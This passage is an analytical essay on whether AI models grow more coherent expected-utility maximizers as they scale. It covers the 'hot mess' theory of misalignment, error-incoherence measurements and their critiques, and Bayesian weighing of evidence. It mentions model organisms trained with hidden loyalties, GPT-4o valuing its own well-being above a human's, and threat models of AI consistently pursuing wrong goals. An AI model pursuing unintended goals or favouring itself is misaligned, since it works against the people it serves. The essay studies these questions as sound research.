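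Coherence could plausibly rise or fall as models get larger. A larger model can learn a general pattern that a smaller one misses, such as a single ranking behind many separate choices. It can also learn more exceptions to the pattern, which is close to Bales's worry about agents that notice finer differences. A supporter who relied before 2025 on coherence rising with size would therefore have been making a risky prediction in Popper's sense.

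**The consistency extends to new choices.** Yudkowsky came close to predicting this in 2021, when he argued that coherent thinking carries over to unfamiliar situations. The later ladder experiment suggests that consistency carries over less well to outcomes that differ only slightly.

**Stated choices may not reflect the preferences that guide action.** Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's main arguments concern what agents do with money, energy and other resources. Bales likewise defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another when offered both. An answer to a hypothetical question reveals such a preference only if the model would make the same choice for real. The 2026 experiments on medical decisions and writing tasks found large gaps between models' stated choices and their actions.

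A supporter might answer that a chatbot acts by producing text, so its answers are its actions. The last assumption would then be unnecessary, but the trend would show only that larger models answer questions more consistently. The coherence thesis matters because of what AI systems might do outside a questionnaire.

A more basic weakness is that the theorem contributes very little to the derivation. Suppose training penalizes contradictory answers, larger models respond more to this penalty, and they apply what they learn to new questions. Their answers to the questionnaire will then contain fewer cycles, even if no agent ever loses money through a cycle. The losses in step 1 matter only as a possible reason for the penalty, and developers have a simpler reason, which is that people find a chatbot less useful when it contradicts itself.

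## Did anyone predict the opposite?

Yes. In March 2023, almost two years before the 2025 study, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Google Brain, published a blog post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, "the less coherent its behavior tends to be", and he expected this to hold for AI.

He was objecting to one step in a common argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument requires the AI to be what he called supercoherent, meaning it pursues a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution. He called this an unstated assumption, although Omohundro and Yudkowsky had both argued for something close to it.

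Some of Sohl-Dickstein's reasons came from observation. Humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves, and he saw no clear sign that smarter people do this less. When language models did something unexpected, their behavior depended on small details of the prompt or on chance, and they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other goal.

He also had a theoretical reason. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, and he expected it to be harder for more complex systems to satisfy. Training a model on one objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective later. For example, developers first train a language model to predict text, but most people use it for something else.

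### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 acquaintances for their judgments. All had or were working toward a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

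He asked the raters to judge coherence by how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. The first criterion is close to the coherence thesis, and the 2025 study tested something similar when it fitted utilities to models' answers.

The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held separately for living creatures, organizations and machine learning models. The raters also considered machine learning models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

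The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the overall pattern was strong enough to hold despite this disagreement, but said the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question measured. He called the survey a pilot. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an early response, found his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

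One problem is that people may find intelligent behavior harder to understand. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people can explain fewer of its actions. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of Sohl-Dickstein's later work by the forum user RobertM, raised a related problem. The commenter argued that the first two wordings bring to mind an entity that wants one specific thing, which makes a thermostat seem more coherent than Google.

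The coherence argument does not require simple goals. An agent could want a thousand different things and still be an expected-utility maximizer if it traded them off consistently. The survey may therefore mainly show that researchers find it harder to say what more intelligent things want.

### What a forecast of the opposite adds

One of the four tests for a prediction is whether rival views implied a different result. Mazeika and colleagues compared their result with the view that language models are passive tools. The hot mess hypothesis is a more useful rival because it predicts which way coherence changes with capability. If it were true of the models' preferences, more capable models should have contradicted themselves more in the 2025 study.

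The forecast also makes it hard to argue that everyone expected coherence to rise. An experienced researcher had publicly predicted that it would fall. The survey's raters knew the field but not his hypothesis, and their rankings of existing models were consistent with it. The gradient claim was therefore riskier than it may look now, so its success counts for more.

The failure of an opposite forecast is more surprising if there were good reasons for the forecast. If it was based on a weak survey, its failure is not very surprising. Sohl-Dickstein's theoretical reason is stronger, and resembles Bales's worry that more intelligent agents have more preferences to keep consistent.

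The two forecasts also concerned somewhat different things. For machine learning models, Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring how well performance survives small changes to the task or to the random choices made in training. He did not mention preference questionnaires, so the 2025 result counts against a natural extension of his hypothesis but does not come from the test he proposed.

The hot mess hypothesis also doesn't contradict the coherence thesis at every level of intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein allowed that the pattern might break down if sufficiently intelligent entities examined their own behavior and made themselves more coherent. Omohundro expected roughly this of self-improving systems. Coherence could fall for a long time as intelligence increases and then rise, which would make the coherence thesis true even though the gradient claim is false.

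Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry about AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal. The 2025 study reported that the two did rise together when coherence was measured by models' stated preferences. This is the warning sign he had in mind only if he meant coherence to include consistent answers to a questionnaire.

### Measuring how models fail

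Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic and helped to replace the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and examined how their results differed from the correct one. They divided the error into two parts. Bias is a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong result, and variance is the scatter among the model's own results. They then calculated the share of the error that came from variance:

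error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, as it might if it were pursuing a wrong goal, and a score of 1 means its failures are entirely random.

Suppose a model writes code that passes a certain test 90% of the time. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result is 0.9. This is 0.1 short of the target, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total error is 0.10, of which 90% is variance. The same calculation for other pass rates gives:

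| Pass rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

For a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The models in the top and bottom rows are equally variable, but the better one's error-incoherence is nine times as high. For a set of questions, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error.

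The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and several families of open-weight models. The tasks included MMLU, a harder set of science questions called GPQA, software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time the researchers asked it the same question about being disconnected.

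### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more scattered errors, although they were about as accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers could vary more across longer attempts because of how the questions are built, not because of anything in the models. A longer chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two.

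Another result casts doubt on the idea that long reasoning causes the scatter. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is struggling. Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence, because independent errors partly cancel out, but an AI acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

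The results for model size were mixed:

| Test | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Easy MMLU questions, Qwen3 | Lower |
| Hardest MMLU questions, Qwen3 | Higher, but with a noisy trend |
| Hardest MMLU questions, Gemma 3 | Higher |
| Hardest MMLU questions, Llama 3 | No rise |
| Hardest GPQA questions, all three families | Generally higher |
| Imitating an optimizer | Higher |

In the last test, the researchers trained small neural networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a mathematical function's lowest point. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

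RobertM objected that the smaller networks had missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about an AI that can reach the target but has a different goal. He also argued that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

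Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He pointed to a figure in which incoherence rises robustly with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two are the 2023 survey and the experiment with tiny networks. The results were mixed in the third setting, which tested language models, so the evidence that larger language models fail less coherently is weak.

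His summary was more cautious than his 2023 hypothesis. He said greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce" the incoherence of errors on a fixed task. He also expected smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and said the open question was what their remaining failures would look like. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the 2025 trend.

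### A tiny error can count as highly incoherent

The main criticism is that the ratio ignores the size of the error. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its incoherence score is close to the maximum, yet it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He still thought the nearly perfect model would be much better than one whose errors came from bias, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ from one occasion to the next. He made an exception for a model that developers had trained toward a bad goal.

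This is a reasonable defense of the ratio as a description of failures. An engineer who wants to know whether accidents have a common cause can ignore how often they happen. But the defense doesn't help show that intelligent agents are less coherent overall, because the ratio leaves out everything they do correctly.

The researchers conceded much of this. One of them wrote in the discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on its conference page still uses "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues say in their revised summary that bias and variance both fall as models grow. Larger models therefore vary less in absolute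 terms, even where variance makes up more of their error.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined how the ratio behaves on multiple-choice questions. The ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to a question, divided by the number of wrong answers. They used the original study's code to score invented examples. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets 1.0, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. A model that spreads its nine answers evenly over three options gets 0.94, so by this measure it is more coherent than the first model.

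The ratio can therefore rise with size even if larger models change their answers less often. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions 30 times each. On 30 questions it gives the same wrong answer every time, which makes 900 errors. On the other 70 its usual answer is correct, but it gives a wrong answer 100 times in total. Its error-incoherence is about 100/1,000, or 10%. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time on only two questions, which makes 60 errors, and gives an occasional wrong answer 60 times in total on the rest. It changes its answer less often than the small model, but its error-incoherence is 60/120, or 50%.

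Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often an answer differs from the model's usual one. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families was less inconsistent than the smallest by all four measures.

These results go against the 2023 hypothesis, and they come from a test similar to the one Sohl-Dickstein proposed. The MMLU samples differed in the example questions that came before each test question, which is one of the small changes to the task he had suggested. Larger models gave steadier answers despite these changes. Some of this steadiness comes from knowledge, however, since a model that knows the answer to a question will usually repeat it.

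### Two meanings of coherence

The 2025 and 2026 studies measured different properties, so they do not contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes are consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task. A larger model can have fewer preference cycles and make fewer errors, even if a larger share of its remaining errors is random.

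A model can have repeatable answers or coherent preferences without having both. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse, the horse over a car, and the car over the kayak, and gives the same three answers every time. Its answers are repeatable, but its preferences form a cycle. Conversely, a commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an expected-utility maximizer facing a skilled opponent should play each move a third of the time, so its moves would vary from game to game even though its preferences are coherent.

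The two studies also interpret an even split in opposite ways. If a language model chooses the kayak over the horse half the time, then under the 2025 study's Thurstonian model it values them about equally, which is perfectly coherent. If it answers a multiple-choice exam question correctly half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half, the 2026 study's main measure counts about 95% of the error as scatter. Both readings make sense, because only the exam question has a correct answer.

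Graham and colleagues warn that variation in answers may reflect indifference or an ambiguous question. They cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues, who added a neutral option to questions in which a model chooses between the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o took the neutral option every time. To avoid this problem, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 times, and another AI grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. The researchers do not take this as proof of coherence, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

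The two lines of work overlap most in the 2025 study's measure of decisiveness, which partly reflects repeatability and rose with capability. Graham and colleagues found the same trend in the 2026 data. Larger models are steadier where the studies overlap, and the apparent conflict comes mostly from dividing variance by a shrinking total.

The 2025 measure is closer to what the coherence argument is about. A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences, and the expected utility theorem doesn't explain why an agent gets an exam question wrong. A shopkeeper who makes random mistakes in adding up bills will lose money, but may still have consistent preferences about what to buy and sell. However, someone whose preferences change at random can lose money much as an agent with a preference cycle does, for example by paying a dollar to swap a kayak for a horse on Monday and another dollar to swap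 back on Tuesday.

The 2026 study observed what models do on tasks, including software repairs that take many steps, which is an advantage because the coherence thesis is about behavior. Omohundro's chess robot would have to keep working toward the same goal for a long time, so if errors on long tasks are mostly scatter, it would be harder to build than the questionnaire results suggest. One commenter on RobertM's post replied that AI companies are working hard to make models stay on task for longer, because customers want them to finish long tasks.

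Comparing separate attempts at a task also cannot show whether a model is consistent within each attempt. A model might adopt a different goal in every conversation and pursue it steadily until the end. Its behavior would look like a hot mess across 30 conversations, even if it acted like an expected-utility maximizer within each one. Another commenter doubted that such a model would be stable, since a model that did not keep its goal between conversations might also lose it during one. The researcher who proposed the new name for the measure listed consistency within a single attempt as one kind of coherence the study had not examined.

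## Would the trend be expected even if the coherence thesis were false?

Even if AI systems never behave like expected-utility maximizers, however advanced they become, the stronger language models of 2024 might still have given more consistent answers than the weaker ones. The stronger models may make fewer mistakes on questions of every kind, may have learned more accurately a ranking of outcomes that is common in human writing, or may keep more closely to the character that developers train into them. None of these explanations involves money pumps or avoidable losses. The more probable they make the trend even if the thesis is false, the less the trend supports the thesis.

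### Fewer mistakes of every kind

Imagine a model with a fixed ranking of three outcomes, which gives the wrong answer about each pair with probability e. Its answers form a cycle in two cases. It can get only the best-against-worst pair wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or it can get that pair right and both of the others wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives:

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

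With an error rate of 50%, the model has a cycle 25% of the time. The cycle rate falls to 9% at an error rate of 10%, and to about 1% at an error rate of 1%. The ranking is the same in each case, so a falling error rate alone can reduce cycles from the rate produced by random choices to roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues report for the largest models. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5% corresponds to an error rate of about 2.6%.

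A uniform error rate doesn't fit all of GPT-4o's results, though. If GPT-4o had misreported only 2.6% of pairs, a good estimate of its ranking should have predicted about 97% of the choices left out of the fit, but the fitted utilities predicted 92%. Part of the gap could be error in the estimates, and part may be because mistakes fall mostly on close pairs. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking lowers the accuracy of the fit but doesn't create a cycle.

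*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this concentration on close pairs when language models compared texts. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was almost entirely indecisive about close pairs, but its judgments of the easier pairs were enough to recover a ranking about as good as the rankings from much more consistent models.

The mistakes must also persist across repeated answers, because the 2025 study asked each question 20 times. If a model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, the majority of 20 independent answers will be wrong only about 3% of the time. With a 10% error rate, the majority will almost never be wrong. If the researchers counted cycles among majority answers, the weak models must have been wrong nearly half the time on many pairs, or have made the same mistake about a pair every time. Strong position bias could produce the near-even splits.

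If larger models simply make fewer errors, they should also be more consistent in tasks that have little to do with their values. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that the larger model in each family generally produced fewer inconsistent sets of three when judging texts, although on one dataset the smaller model was more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work on models as judges and likewise finds that weaker judges contradict themselves more.

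The pattern does not always hold between models from different companies. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, GPT-4o's preferences violated transitivity 4.7% of the time. Those of Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, both released later, violated it 12.2% and 15.3% of the time.

### Facts compared with values

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested facts and values with the same method. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks have correct answers: which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They varied the wording, the order and the letters used as labels.

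They looked for inconsistency that random error could not explain. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its answers come from one ranking with equally noisy scores for all items, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this standard and subtracted the shortfall that noise alone produced in simulations. The remainder, in percentage points, was:

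| Model | City populations | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 5.8 | 9.2 |

The models rank in nearly the same order for consistency on cities as on jokes, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. We would expect this if consistency were a general skill. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, was the least consistent on every task, including half-lives.

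The moral dilemma results fit this explanation less well. Their rank correlation with the city results is only about 0.46, and Qwen 3.6 35B was almost perfectly consistent about cities but among the least consistent about whom to sacrifice. A model can therefore become reliable about facts without becoming equally reliable about values, though seven models are too few to establish how common this is.

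Some of these inconsistencies clearly go beyond noise. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random error can explain the results. But their test assumes equal noise for every item, and the Thurstonian model in the 2025 study lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others. Preferences that fit such a model can fail the test, but their majority choices can't form a cycle, so the model can't explain the choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

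Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to use one ranking that puts Denver 41st among the 50 cities and others that put it third. For factual questions, they interpret this switching as confusion about particular items. A model that learned Denver's population would stop producing the cycles that result, so better knowledge could reduce contradictions even when the mistakes aren't random.

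Knowledge may not be enough, though. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models often have the relevant numbers but don't use them reliably when comparing two things, and that features such as each one's popularity also influence their answers.

Factual mistakes can also be stable. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when they reworded a question or asked it in another language, but often not when they used a substantially different kind of prompt. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o's utilities were similarly stable across wordings and languages. That stability is therefore weak evidence that the utilities reflect more than the model's ordinary habits of answering.

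### Does falling noise explain the lottery trend?

Falling noise can also reproduce the lottery trend, but only with an additional assumption. Suppose a model's underlying values for gambles match expected utility exactly, and each fitted utility contains a random error with standard deviation s. For a coin flip between two outcomes, the gap between the lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility combines the error for the lottery with half the error for each outcome. The average size of this gap is:

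√(2/π) × s × √(1 + ¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.98s

If s falls from 1.0 to 0.3, the average gap falls from about 0.98 to 0.29. The errors in the 2025 study covered almost exactly this range.

Explaining the trend by noise also requires that the values underneath the noise already fit expected utility. A model that judged every coin flip by its better prize would have an average error of about 0.56 even without noise, if the outcomes' utilities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The strongest models had smaller errors, so they can't have been using that rule. A skeptic who attributes the trend to noise therefore has to concede that capable models value simple gambles roughly as the theory requires, perhaps because they blend their impressions of the prizes.

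More demanding tests probably reveal problems besides noise. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models for amounts of money instead of simple choices. If a model judges that someone would pay $300 for a bicycle and $200 for a tent, it should also judge that $100 would make up for swapping the bicycle for the tent. The paper concludes that no single utility function faithfully summarizes such answers. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so a model could fail this test and still have coherent preferences of its own.

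Buchanan and Foster found that an irrelevant third investment changed the strength of models' own preferences. They argue that a model can reason well and still choose incoherently, because a choice between competing aims has no correct answer. If they are right, a model that makes fewer factual mistakes won't necessarily have more coherent preferences, so a skeptic of the coherence thesis needs some other reason to expect accuracy and coherence to improve together.

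### A ranking learned from human writing

Even if the coherence thesis were false, training on human writing could give larger models more coherent preferences. People disagree about many things, but almost everyone prefers a fall in poverty to an asteroid impact. A model that predicts text well will learn such patterns, and a larger model should learn more of them.

The best evidence for this explanation is what Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models and found that more capable models valued outcomes more similarly, even when different companies had made them. They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score, and found that the differences within these groups shrank as scores rose. They suggest that training on overlapping text is the likely cause.

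The coherence thesis doesn't predict this convergence, since coherent agents could have completely different values. Noise reduction alone doesn't predict it either, since a less noisy model's answers could fit any ranking. The convergence suggests that something the models have in common determines much of what they prefer.

The greater similarity between larger models' fitted utilities doesn't show that their underlying values became more alike. Suppose the true utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. If half the variation in each model's fitted utilities is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.45. If only a tenth is noise, it will be about 0.81. The models would appear to converge because their fitted utilities contained less noise. A drop in noise, combined with a ranking the models already largely shared, could therefore explain both the convergence and the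 decline in preference cycles.

Some of the values are hard to explain by simple imitation. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse these rankings, but they might still arise from patterns in text that no individual author intended, such as how often and in what tone people write about each country.

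The lottery trend is also hard to explain as imitation of human choices. People violate expected utility theory in the Allais experiment, so a model that imitated them more accurately might violate it in the same ways. But models are also trained on textbooks that explain how to calculate expected values, and nobody has established which influence is stronger. The shift toward hyperbolic discounting fits imitation better.

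Human writing also contains more than one ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that the largest group of human answers to the moral dilemmas, about 59%, protected vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. Another 26% protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A model that reproduced this mixture would often contradict itself. Gemma 4 31B instead used a single ranking that resembled the largest human group's, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B used at least two that resembled neither group's. Something other than exposure to human opinion must have made the newer model use only one.

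### One consistent character

Post-training is an obvious candidate explanation, since developers use it to turn a predictor of many people's writing into a single assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, provide some of the best evidence that it matters. They fitted utilities to models' choices among 500 items and measured the strength of the fitted preferences from 0 (complete indifference) to 100 (complete certainty). Contradictory answers lower this score because they push the fitted utilities closer together.

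| Model | Post-training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 200,000 examples, by the researchers | 18 |
| Qwen3 14B | Full, by Alibaba | 65.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | "Think" version | 33.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | "Instruct" version | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Full, by Meta | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B | Full, by DeepSeek | 67.7 |

The two Qwen models are the same size and started from the same base model, but their scores differ by 47 points. The researchers did train their version on some additional web text before post-training it. The lightly trained version solved 82% of a set of grade-school math problems, so it wasn't simply broken. The two OLMo models also share a base, and their scores differ by 28 points. Some of that gap may come from how the Think version formats its reasoning, which seems to have disrupted another of the researchers' tests.

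Later training can undo the effect. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished Qwen model on invented documents, its score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 on average. They then trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting changes to the finished model, which lowered the score only to 44.5. With OLMo's Instruct version, changes learned before post-training did not lower the score, while changes learned afterward lowered it by 17 to 29 points. Post-training therefore seems to contribute something to coherence that further training can easily damage.

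The Arcadia Alignment research note *your model organisms might be fried* found similar damage in models that researchers had trained to have flaws, such as hidden loyalties. Almost all had less decisive preferences than the models they came from, even though most still did well on MMLU. A model's preferences can therefore become less coherent while it keeps most of its general knowledge, which is hard to explain if coherence is only a side effect of knowing more. But the damaged models also followed instructions less well, so they may have become worse at answering the questionnaire.

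The same note reports that more capable models within a family had more coherent preferences. If a company trains its small and large models in much the same way, post-training can't fully explain this unless the larger models learn the assistant's character more thoroughly. The note also reports that the relationship across families was less regular among the most capable models.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) explains why comparing a base model with its finished version can be a misleading test of post-training. The base models it tested could not do the judging task at all, so the difference between the versions included the basic ability to do what the prompt asked. The GLM-4.5 base model may have scored low on the ladder for the same reason. Comparing two kinds of post-training on the same base, as with OLMo, reduces this problem.

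Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how post-training might turn mixed opinions into firm ones. They trained three base models on answers from pairs of groups that disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying each group's share in steps of 10%. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. When most of the examples came from Democrats, for instance, an even larger share of the model's answers agreed with Democrats. A smaller shift carried over to new questions. The exaggeration largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

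This process would make a model more decisive, but it wouldn't necessarily remove cycles. Majority opinions can themselves form a cycle, as the board members' votes on three plans did, and exaggerating each majority strengthens the cycle. For the result to resemble one person's ranking, training has to favor one group's answers across many questions. Liu and colleagues did this by training models on a single group, but they did not test for transitivity.

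Post-training could be the process that makes AI systems coherent, rather than a rival explanation for the trend, if developers keep removing contradictions until none are left that could cause the system a loss. But developers may only want an assistant that seems like the same character from one conversation to the next. They could stop once users no longer notice contradictions, and the assistant might still waste money in a complicated series of trades. The 2025 trend would then appear even if no AI system ever came close to maximizing expected utility.

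### What was visible before February 2025

Someone who followed research on language models could have predicted part of the trend. *Revealed Rationality* describes several earlier studies. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at different prices, in questions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. They scored its choices on an index that equals 1 when the choices contain no contradictions and falls the more the budgets must be shrunk to remove them. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so GPT-3.5 had limited opportunity to contradict itself.

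Also in 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that early language models departed from rational choice and that later models did so less. This is the closest of these studies to a forecast of the trend, because it compares successive models. In 2024, Raman and colleagues divided economic rationality into many skills and gave models "report cards" on them.

Other evidence gave less reason to expect the trend. Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that several families of models gave systematically incoherent probabilities. A forecaster might also have expected little further improvement because GPT-3.5's score was already nearly perfect, although the 2025 study's broader questions left plenty of room for improvement.

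Simple extrapolation would therefore probably have predicted the direction of the trend correctly. Language models were improving on most tests, later models had made fewer errors in rational choice, and weak models could be expected to do badly on a questionnaire about preferences, as they did on other tests. Extrapolation would not have predicted the size of the correlations, or that the improvement would extend from choices about budgets to preferences about asteroid impacts and citizenship for AIs. The direction was also not obvious to everyone, since Sohl-Dickstein had predicted the opposite.

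### How likely was the trend without the thesis?

Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how likely the trend would be if the coherence thesis were false. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but rough figures can illustrate it. Suppose a general decline in errors had a 60% chance of producing such a trend on its own, while a shared human ranking and post-training each had a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the three would have produced it is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20%. The trend would then have been about 80% likely even if the thesis were false.

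All three explanations would also apply if the thesis were true. The thesis adds only the possibility that a pressure toward coherence was already affecting the chatbots of 2024. If there was a 30% chance that this would produce the trend, the total probability of the trend rises from about 80% to 86%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.07, so someone who began with even odds on the thesis should now give it a probability of 52%. Even if the thesis had guaranteed the trend, the ratio would be only about 1.24 and the probability 55%.

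A lower probability without the thesis makes a large difference. The next table assumes that the trend was 90% likely if the thesis is true:

| Probability of the trend if the thesis is false | Likelihood ratio | Thesis, starting from 50% | Thesis, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 90% | 69% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 24% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 53% | 22% |

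Choosing the top row means believing that the trend would have been very surprising if the coherence thesis were false. That belief was reasonable for people who thought language models had no stable values at all. It is harder to defend for anyone who knew that models were becoming more reliable at almost everything else, and harder still given the evidence that they improved similarly at judging texts.

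The hot mess hypothesis somewhat lowers the probability of the trend if the coherence thesis is false. Suppose that, in that case, there was a 25% chance that something like Sohl-Dickstein's view was right, and that the trend was 20% likely if it was right and 80% likely if it was wrong. The overall probability of the trend is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 65%. With the table's 90% for the trend if the thesis is true, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, enough to raise someone's confidence in the thesis from 50% to 58%.

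The estimated probability of the trend if the thesis is true may also be too high. If coherence appears only in much more advanced systems, the thesis gave little reason to expect the 2025 trend.

The lottery results could be stronger evidence for the thesis than the decline in cycles, because explaining them by noise requires an additional assumption. If they were 50% likely even if the thesis were false, they could at most double the odds that it is true. But a supporter who counts them as separate evidence also has to count the shift toward hyperbolic discounting, which would be more likely if models were imitating people than if the thesis were true.

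Better evidence would come from a result that the rival explanations make unlikely. For example, researchers could choose factual and value comparisons that are equally difficult for a small model, then test larger models from the same family. If contradictions about values disappeared much faster than contradictions about facts, a general decline in errors could not explain the difference. Repeating the test with several kinds of post-training on the same base models would show whether the assistant's character could explain it.
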